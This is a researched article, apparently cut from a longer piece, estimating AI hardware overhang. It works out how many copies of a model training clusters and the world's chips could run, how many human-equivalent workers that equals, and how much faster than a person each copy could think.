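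Hanson pointed out that the model omits how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of people and the power of their machines. If extra researchers were always as productive as the first ones, the best plan would be to stop work until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day. The software would follow the hardware almost at once, leaving hardly any overhang. Sandberg's example, in which 10,000 people fail to match ten years of work by 1,000, describes the opposite extreme and could leave a gap of decades. Most of the disagreement about the size of an overhang is about where AI research falls between these extremes, and neither side offers a measurement.

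Individual cases can be read as evidence for the importance of either algorithms or hardware. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took it as evidence for the importance of algorithms. Bayesian Investor (2017), a blog, replies that researchers with the machine-learning knowledge of 2015 and the hardware of 2020 could have found the same program by trial and error, because the extra computing power would have made up for the missing insight.

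Chess shows how far software can lag behind hardware. IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish reaches the same level on a personal computer from 1994. Better algorithms had the same effect as 100 times more compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. So in 1997, ordinary computers could already have played at a champion's level if anyone had known how to program them. However, Stockfish's programmers had much faster computers and decades of further experience, so this does not show that anyone could have written it in 1994. Chess programs based on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's leading AI models, also adapt less well to slow machines, so an overhang this large may be less likely for neural networks.

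*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* makes a stronger case that software's lag behind hardware is short. Programmers often use new hardware to run new kinds of algorithms instead of running old ones faster, so each generation of machines partly resets the limits on software. No engineer could make a modern video-game engine run on a graphics card from around 2000. People exhausted the potential of those old machines long ago, and on this view they do not need decades to explore each new generation.

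Grace makes a related objection to Bostrom's argument. If hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly replace good software, she would expect the first project that reaches the human level to be using plenty of it already. She concludes that the hardware overhang has probably been used up by then. A reader of her guide replies that more hardware might be useless until the right algorithm exists, and then suddenly become useful. The same reader notes that this leaves unexplained why the algorithm would make such a sudden difference.

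The premise that software progress is independent of hardware was more plausible in 2010 than it is now. Since then, developers have improved AI largely by training similar kinds of model with more and more compute, so hardware has become one of the main inputs to software progress. The original argument applies best if human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has discovered yet, as some researchers still expect.

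### Estimates of the brain's compute

Forecasters have often used the brain to judge when hardware reaches the human level. AI Impacts defines human-level hardware as machines that perform as many computations as a brain for no more than it costs to run a brain. If brain-based estimates were reliable, anyone could work out when hardware reached that level and use the years since then to calculate how much spare hardware had built up.

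Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. As a check, Moravec calculated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

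The method leaves a lot of room for error. Moravec's first estimate, in 1974, was 100 times lower than his later one, and part of the increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. In the 1998 commentary, Sandberg counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and got a figure 100 times higher than Moravec's. With a doubling time of two years, an error of that size moves the date of parity by about 13 years.

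Grace put prices on a wider set of estimates in 2015. She assumed that a given amount of computing became ten times cheaper every four years, and worked out when each version of the brain would cost no more than a person paid $100 an hour:

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
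| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating each neuron's signals | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, adding the cells' electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, adding the cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

If prices have kept falling at that rate, Moravec's figure implies that in 2026 the wages of one $100-an-hour worker would pay for about 18,000 copies of a human-level AI. The 10²² estimate implies that one copy would cost as much as about 18,000 such workers. These estimates are too far apart to show whether an overhang exists.

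The estimates also differ because Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the hardware needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail, while Moravec estimates what efficient programs would need to do the same job as large groups of neurons. Human-level software may need a different amount from either. AI Impacts notes that human-level AI could come before hardware matches the brain if its software is more efficient than the brain's.

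Estimates of the brain's computing power are more useful for testing the claim that hardware alone is enough. Grace argues that if people knew they had passed human-level hardware and nothing dramatic had happened, they could rule out hardware mattering overwhelmingly more than software. Hardware passed Moravec's threshold in about 2009 without producing human-level AI, which counts against the idea that it would appear as soon as the machines were cheap. This doesn't yet count against the forecast that Shulman and Sandberg examined, which allows two decades for the software, or until about 2029 on Moravec's figure.

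Moravec's 1998 paper also suggests a comparison that doesn't depend on the brain, between the compute that trains a system and the compute that runs each copy. He expected manufacturers to train robot software on big computers, perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of anything that would fit in a robot, and then copy the finished program into huge numbers of robots. Developers today can measure both quantities for their own models.

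## Could the computers that train a model run many copies of it?

The argument from slow software progress requires years of delay while hardware gets ahead, but a developer could also run many copies of a model as soon as training ends. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the developer already controls a very large cluster of chips that can run the finished model. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of graphics processors, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

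### A calculation from 2024

In 2024, a writer on an AI discussion forum estimated how many copies such a cluster could run. The example was Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Its developer, Meta, had trained it on about 24,000 H100s, a type of AI chip made by NVIDIA. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second from this model, counting all its users together. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, then:

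2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 copies per chip

50 × 24,000 chips = 1,200,000 copies

Epoch AI puts an eight-hour day of human thought at 240,000 tokens, or about 8 tokens per second. By that measure, each of the 1.2 million copies would run at about five times human speed. Llama 3 70B was far from human-level AI, but the writer assumed that a human-level model would have a similar ratio of training compute to running compute.

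The number looks large because it is for a smaller model. Meta was also training a version with about 400 billion weights. If throughput falls in proportion to size, the same 24,000 chips could run only about 210,000 copies of it.

### The general formula

For any model and cluster:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

The formula can also start from the training run itself. Training on one token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating one. The model first makes a prediction, and a second pass, which costs about twice as much, then works out how to adjust the weights. A cluster that got through its training text in a given time therefore has enough arithmetic for:

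copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

For a given amount of training text, the number of copies does not depend on the size of the model, because a model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much computation both to train and to run. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, which raises the number of copies.

The number of copies a training cluster can run depends as much on training time as on the amount of training text. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in ten days. At 40 tokens per second per copy, the cluster can do enough arithmetic to run 1.3 million copies. If the developer had used a tenth of the chips for 100 days, the model would be the same, but the smaller cluster could run only 130,000 copies.

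This second formula gives too high an estimate, because chips use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating text than when training. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel. In generation, they have to finish each token before starting the next, and they have to read the model's weights from memory again at each step, which leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. Developers reduce this waste by running hundreds of copies in one batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for every copy.

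### Every copy needs its own memory

A language model generates each new token using its context, which includes its instructions, any documents it has read and everything it has written so far. Reprocessing all of that for every token would waste a lot of computation, so the chips store intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache, which serves as each copy's working memory. Copies on the same machine share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache, which grows with the context.

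Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights that was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index at the time. Its weights take up about 500 gigabytes. A copy with 8,000 tokens of context needs a cache of about 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token. An NVIDIA GB200 rack, which connects 72 chips, has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so after loading the weights it has room for about 46,000 such copies. At the same rate, a million tokens of context would take up 35 gigabytes per copy, and the rack would have room for only about 370 copies.

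The 2024 calculation left out memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 of them, leaving 10 gigabytes for the caches of 50 copies, or 200 megabytes each. Even with a cache as compact as Kimi's, 200 megabytes holds fewer than 6,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. Connecting chips eases the problem because they can split one set of weights and use the rest of their memory for caches.

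A reader of the 2024 calculation argued that memory would matter even more for human-level AI. If such a system needed 100 trillion weights, and each copy's cache were 1% as large as the weights, a million copies would need around 10 million chips. The 100 trillion figure is a guess based on the size of the brain, but with many copies, even small caches can add up to far more memory than the weights.

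Working memory matters more now than it did in 2024 because people increasingly use AI as agents, which carry out long tasks and accumulate long contexts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step agent work now dominates the traffic that AI providers serve, and its benchmark for this work uses contexts of up to a million tokens.

For years, chips' memory improved more slowly than their arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing performance doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and the speed of reading it doubled about every four. At those rates, computing performance grows about 20-fold in a decade, while memory capacity and speed grow less than sixfold.

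More recently, chip makers have been designing for this bottleneck. NVIDIA's GB300 rack can do 50% more arithmetic than the GB200 and has 50% more memory, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, measured up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. It attributes the gain to the extra memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

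### The calculation for a larger model

Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 can generate about 400,000 tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of context and produces 1,000 more. It checked its model of the hardware against 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. Epoch AI also estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second at 8,000 tokens of context, 6 billion at 25,000 and 500 million at 128,000.

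The table below applies the same proportions to a single rack, then to a cluster of 24,000 chips like Meta's. Each copy runs at 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users would accept.

| Context per request | Tokens per second per rack | Copies per rack | Copies on 24,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 400,000 | 11,400 | 3.8 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 120,000 | 3,400 | 1.1 million |
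| 128,000 tokens | 10,000 | 290 | 95,000 |

For requests of 25,000 tokens, a typical length for a coding agent, the number of copies is close to the 1.2 million of 2024, even though Kimi has 14 times as many weights as the 2024 model. It uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic, and the chips are a generation newer.

The figure for long contexts is probably too low. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so in its estimate most of the arithmetic at 128,000 tokens goes into reading the input. A working agent uses nearly the same context at each step, and in the benchmark sessions of Quilici and colleagues, chips can take more than 95% of the input from the cache. This saves arithmetic only if the cache stays in memory between steps.

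Tests with agents also show that the number of copies depends heavily on the chip. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how many agents a system can support at a fixed speed. Wccftech, a technology news site, reports that in the first results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents per chip and an older H200 only 1.4. At those rates, a cluster of 24,000 chips could run about 1.4 million agents on GB300s and 34,000 on H200s. The 2024 calculation used the H100, which is older than the H200, so a cluster of that era would have run far fewer than 1.4 million agents with a model and workload like today's.

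NVIDIA published these results about its own products in a company blog post that covers speeds of 20 and 60 tokens per second. If the count per chip applies to the slower speed, each agent would run at half the pace assumed in 2024.

### Trading training compute for running compute

For many tasks, developers can train a model with less compute and compensate by using more each time they run it, or do the reverse. Epoch AI lists several techniques. To reduce training compute, developers can have the model reason in steps, search through possible moves, or produce many answers and keep the best. To reduce the compute needed to run the model, they can train a small model on an unusually large amount of data or on the outputs of a larger one.

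Epoch AI describes the trade-off with a simple formula, where T is the compute spent on training and I is the compute spent on running:

output ∝ I × T^c

The exponent c is the number of factors of ten a developer saves in running compute for each factor of ten added to training compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests a value of around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling both T and I quadruples output, because there is twice as much compute for running the model and each unit of it does twice as much work.

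On a new model's first day, the cluster that trained it becomes the cluster that runs it, so the compute for training and the compute for running the model grow together. If one developer trains for as long as another on ten times as many chips, then runs the model on all of them, it can get 100 times as much output.

By the same rule, a developer that uses less compute for training can run fewer copies. Suppose it reaches the human level with a tenth of the training compute by using ten times as much compute on each task. Its cluster is also a tenth of the size, so it can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once, and the 1.2 million copies would shrink to the equivalent of 12,000.

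Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a rule of thumb that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute can save about a factor of ten. Combining techniques typically extends this to a few factors of ten, but beyond that, extra compute of one kind can't make up for a lack of the other.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, compares how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models at one level of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. MIRI considers this consistent with earlier estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10 to 100 times as much compute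 when it runs to perform equally well.

Developers who expect to run a model heavily have a reason to push the ratio back towards training. Chinchilla, the standard recipe for choosing a model's size, is designed to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead sets one compute budget for both training the model and generating several answers to each question. The best plan is then to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than Chinchilla recommends. Each answer takes less compute, so the same chips can generate more of them.

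### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is the same computation as running the model for a customer. A developer that trains this way is running large numbers of copies before the model is finished.

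*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes between extra compute used to run models during training and extra compute used to improve a model's answers after release. Only the second reduces how much work a given number of copies can do. Reinforcement learning adds to the compute needed for training, but the finished model may need no more compute per token than before, so the training cluster can still run a great many copies.

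When a released model reasons at length, the same number of copies can run, but each gets less done. If a system reaches human level only by making 100 attempts at each task and choosing the best, 1.2 million copies can work on just 12,000 tasks at a time.

The size of the final training run has also become a poorer guide to how much hardware a developer has. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. As soon as a model is finished, the chips used for experiments could also run copies of it.

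### How many copies are left?

For a cluster of 24,000 chips, these corrections change the estimate from 1.2 million copies to a range from tens of thousands to a few million, depending mainly on the chips and the length of the context. A human-level model might be much larger than Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5. Even if each copy needed 36 chips to itself, the cluster could run more than 600 copies.

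A single copy would fill the whole cluster only if running it took as much computing power as training it. That could happen if the system needed thousands of parallel attempts to match a person on one task. A developer that found a way to reduce the number of attempts could then quickly run more copies on the same machines.

The chips may also be needed for other work. A developer that uses its training cluster to run copies has to delay its next model, and customers are already competing for the remaining chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Human-level copies would have to be worth more than the work they displaced, which seems likely if they could do most of what a skilled person does.

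AI Impacts' objection that new software only replaces slightly worse software applies here too. The training cluster can run many copies of the new model on the first day, but those copies are a jump only if the previous model could not already do most of the same work.

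## How many human-equivalent workers could existing hardware run?

The number of human-equivalent workers depends on the task as well as the number of copies. A copy that produces 40 tokens per second could do a person's day of translation in well under two hours, but might need more than two days for a person's day of programming. The total also depends on how much hardware is available beyond the training cluster. A developer that had just finished a human-level model could also run it on the chips that normally serve its customers, and could rent more. To convert all this hardware into a number of workers, forecasters need to estimate how much computing it takes to do a given amount of human work.

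They have used three:

- **Brain compute.** Divide the operations per second that the chips can perform by an estimate of what the human brain performs. This assumes that the software needs as much arithmetic as a brain.
- **Thinking pace.** Divide the tokens that the chips produce in a day by the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in eight hours. This assumes that a machine's token is worth as much as a person's.
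- **Tokens per task.** Take jobs whose human working time is known, measure how many tokens a model uses to do them, and scale up to a full working day. This assumes that the measured jobs are typical.

### OpenAI's workers in 2025

In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI compared the results of all three methods for OpenAI. It first estimated in two ways how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day.

One estimate started from OpenAI's computing power, which equaled about 1.1 million H100 chips. OpenAI used about 44% of it, or 480,000 chips' worth, to run models. Epoch AI estimated that chips serving customers reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed, so these chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. If GPT-5 takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that is enough for roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

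The other approach started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Outside software that uses OpenAI's models might add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

As a check, Epoch AI noted that Google's models were handling about 35 trillion tokens a day in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that a more recent total from Google very likely included text its models read as well as text they wrote. If the 2025 total did too, Google's output was probably several times smaller than that total, which would make the check weaker.

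The three exchange rates turn OpenAI's capacity into very different numbers of workers:

| Method | Cost of one worker | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Brain compute | 10¹⁵ operations per second | about 100,000 |
| Tokens per software task | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Thinking pace | 240,000 tokens a day | about 80 million |

The figures for software tasks come from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI multiplied that by eight to get a figure for a workday.

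Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Even the low end is about 40 times the roughly 10,000 people who Epoch AI estimates work at the leading AI companies.

### Why the brain gives a smaller number

Epoch AI wrote that the brain-compute figure was around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the numbers it gave, 100,000 and seven million, differ by a factor of about 70.

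Part of the remaining gap comes from the length of the working day. The brain calculation divides a day's computing by what a brain would do in 24 hours, while the token methods divide a day's tokens by what a person does in eight. If each simulated brain also worked only eight hours a day, the same chips could run about 350,000 of them in three shifts. The combined estimate would then be about 20 times that number.

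The rest comes from how little arithmetic GPT-5 does for each token. Thinking at a person's pace takes about 8.3 tokens per second. By Epoch AI's estimates, running GPT-5 at that speed takes 0.8 trillion to 5 trillion operations per second, which is 200 to 1,200 times fewer than the 10¹⁵ that Epoch AI assumed for the brain. Either GPT-5 needs far less arithmetic than a brain to do the same thinking, or its tokens contain less thought than a person's. GPT-5 uses many tokens on software tasks, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

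The brain method is also only as reliable as its estimate of the brain's computing power. With Moravec's figure of 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, OpenAI's chips could have run nearly 4 million brains around the clock. With Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ for simulating each neuron's signals, they could have run just over 100.

For existing models, tokens per task is the most informative method because it measures finished work, but it relies on software tasks and a single model. Nobody can measure how many tokens a human-level system would need for a day's work until something close to it exists, so estimates based on these counts assume it would need about as many as current models do.

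### Workers who can't do every job

Epoch AI stated that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees in 2025, because people can do many tasks that AI systems fail at no matter how much compute they use.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. If a later model did, and needed about as much computing as current ones, its developer could have millions of such employees on the first day.

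### The world's chips

Epoch AI's May 2026 hardware model can be used to extend the same calculation to much of the world's AI hardware. It covers the GB200 and GB300 racks, which use NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

In the middle case, with requests of 25,000 tokens, these chips could produce 6 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6. That is enough for about 720 million copies to think simultaneously at a person's pace of 8.3 tokens per second. Running 24 hours a day, the chips could do as much thinking each day as 2.2 billion people do in an eight-hour day.

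Software work at GPT-5's rate would take 28 to 280 tokens per second for each worker during those eight hours. This reduces the middle case to between 65 million and 650 million workers a day. The table does the same for each length of request:

| Context per request | Output tokens per second | Workers at thinking pace | Workers using 800,000 tokens a day | Workers using 8 million tokens a day |
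|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 180 million | 54 million | 5.4 million |

Applying GPT-5's token use to Kimi K2.6 is reasonable because the two models score similarly on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The bottom row is probably too low for agents that reuse a cached context. The top row fits a chatbot better than a worker, since few jobs need so little background.

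No single developer controls all of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with a tenth of the Blackwell chips could run 6.5 million to 65 million human-equivalent software workers on requests of 25,000 tokens. If its AI could do most remote jobs, the developer could afford to rent many more chips, but rival developers would be bidding for them too.

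### How fast the number is growing

Epoch AI puts growth in the capacity to run models at 3.4-fold a year. That capacity depends on computing power, which was growing 3.4-fold a year in May 2026, and on the speed at which chips can read their memory, which was growing 4.1-fold. Over the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits growth in capacity.

Later evidence suggests the growth of raw computing power has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually slow towards the same rate.

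Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The finding uses a measure Li introduced, which counts a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its arithmetic. By that measure, each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

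Multiplying Blackwell's capacity at the end of 2025 by 4.6 would raise the middle case to between 300 million and 3 billion software workers. This is only a rough guide to late 2026, because the growth figure also covers other makers' chips.

At this pace of growth, software delays matter more than they did in Shulman and Sandberg's argument. Hardware that doubles every two years takes about four and a half years to grow 4.6-fold, and the total computing power of the world's chips recently grew that much in one year. However, the older rate measures only how much computing a dollar buys, while the recent one also includes a huge increase in spending. Investors would probably not keep spending at this rate through a long period in which AI stopped improving.

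### Hundreds of millions of agents

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimates how many agents the next wave of chips could support. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye therefore calculated the number of chips from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code or Codex.

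Existing hardware could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with the most capable models, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee, so Li and Bye equate these agents with about 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

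The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Those copies would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

These counts are in hours, so they do not reflect how much an agent gets done in an hour. Agents can work much faster than people, but Li and Bye caution that agents' work varies in quality. The counts also include chips that factories had not yet made in October 2026, and slow data centre construction could delay their use.

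The count depends heavily on the model, because the most capable models need 11 to 58 times as much hardware per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first human-level AI is more likely to resemble these models, since developers usually reach a new level of ability with a large system and later find ways to provide it with less hardware.

### Forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 the leading developers' chips could run many millions of automated AI researchers. He thought they might do as much work as 100 million human researchers working day and night.

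In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which one company automates AI research during 2027. They later said that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The numbers of copies come from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by co-author Dean (2025).

Dean expects the leading company to hold 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 and to use 6% of its share to run AI researchers. It would use about 35% for their experiments, because it would run short of compute for experiments before it ran short of researchers.

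In Dean's detailed projections, 6% of the company's compute runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027. By the end of the year it runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. The supplement's summary gives a higher figure for the end of the year, about a million copies at 500 words per second. At Epoch AI's thinking pace, all of these represent large workforces:

| Dean's projection | Copies | Speed of each copy | Human-equivalent workers a day |
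|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 tokens per second | 25 million |
| Late 2027, detailed projection | 600,000 | 430 tokens per second | 93 million |
| Late 2027, summary | 1 million | 500 words per second | 240 million |

The number of workers also depends on how the company divides its chips. In one of Dean's examples, 1,000 specialised chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. If the company instead spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it at a time, the same chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The faster copies produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, so the company gets much less labour from the same chips.

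Dean's forecast looks cautious beside Epoch AI's count for 2025. The same thinking-pace method gives about 80 million workers that OpenAI could run in October 2025, more than three times Dean's figure for early 2027. The OpenAI figure covers all the chips that served its models, while Dean's covers a small part of one company's computing. Dean also assumes a much larger model, with about 10 trillion weights active for each token, compared with Epoch AI's highest estimate of 300 billion for GPT-5.

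Dean's forecast for early 2027 therefore gives some idea of how many workers there would be if human-level AI were very large. The 300,000 copies would produce about 6 trillion tokens a day. Even if each worker needed 8 million tokens a day, the most GPT-5 typically used for software work, the copies would equal about 750,000 people. They would equal only one person if a day of that person's work took about 25 million times as many tokens as a person thinks in eight hours.

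## How much faster than a person would each copy think?

A million copies working at human speed and 10,000 copies working at 100 times human speed equal the same number of human workers, but the faster copies would finish a job much sooner if its steps have to happen in order. Forecasters have expected machines' most extreme lead over people to be in serial speed, the rate at which one copy gets through such steps.

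### Neurons and chips

The classic argument compares the parts of a brain with those of a computer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second at most, compared with 300 million metres per second for light travelling between processors.

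Bostrom imagines a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that physics allows a million-fold speed-up without shrinking the brain or cooling it. At that speed, a mind would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

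In Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, most workers are emulations, and running one 1,000 times as fast takes about 1,000 times as much hardware. An hour of thought, as the emulation experiences it, therefore costs roughly the same at any speed, up to some limit. Hanson expects typical workers to run at about 1,000 times human speed.

Thinking speed depends on how many steps each thought takes as well as on the switching rate. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 8.3 tokens per second, which gives a neuron time to fire only about 24 times per token. The brain can think at this pace in so few steps because billions of neurons work at once.

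A language model goes through far more steps in sequence. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer needs four large multiplications, one after another, which makes 320 steps per token. Each step involves hundreds of millions of calculations and heavy data traffic between processors and memory. Erdil (2025) calculates in *Inference economics of language models* that this model could produce at most 234 tokens per second on NVIDIA's H100 chips. At two billion cycles per second, each token takes more than eight million cycles, so the chips' ten-million-fold advantage in switching rate shrinks to a 28-fold advantage in thinking pace.

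### Measured speeds in 2026

Commercial services run well below such limits. In spring 2026, Epoch AI spot-checked four leading models and found speeds of about 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user. In September, Artificial Analysis reported 54 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while its *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* page listed 71. Measured speeds vary with how busy the provider is.

Providers used to have little reason to make models run faster. According to Epoch AI, people once considered a model fast enough if it kept up with human reading speed. That standard stopped making sense when developers began putting models inside agents, which take many steps before a person reads anything.

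AI companies now charge extra for faster output. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" that ran Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times as fast. Simon Willison (2026) noted in his blog post *Claude* that it cost six times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Anthropic describes fast mode as the same model, set up to favour speed over cost. The premium has since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists fast mode at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price, or $80 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists fast mode at twice the standard rate.

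Specialised chips can run models much faster. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed. Only a small group of customers had access at first. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a Cerebras blog post, reports that this is five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 150 tokens per second for Claude.

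| Service | Tokens per second for each copy | Multiple of human thinking pace |
|---|---|---|
| Four leading models, standard speed, spring 2026 | 30 to 60 | 4 to 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard speed, September 2026 | 54 to 71 | 7 to 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 |

One model's price rises steeply with speed. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page on a software directory, lists output at $40 per million tokens at standard speed, $20 for work submitted in batches, and $80 in fast mode. Ultrafast costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that.

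Customers seem willing to pay a lot for speed. Erdil found that the speeds and prices of AI services in 2024 fitted a rule in which a token is worth about eight times as much if it arrives twice as fast. He inferred this from what providers offered rather than from what customers gained. Whether a faster copy is worth more than extra copies depends on the work.

### Why more chips stop helping

Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second, so a single chip would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. The weights don't fit in one H100's memory, but even if they did, the chip would be limited to 24 tokens per second.

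Splitting the weights among several chips shortens the reading time, but the chips then have to combine their partial results after each of the 320 steps. The more chips take part, the longer each exchange takes. Erdil's simplest model, applied to Llama 3 70B, gives:

milliseconds per token = 42 ÷ chips + 0.64 × (√chips − 1)

The first term is the reading time and the second is the time spent on exchanges.

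| Chips working on one copy | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

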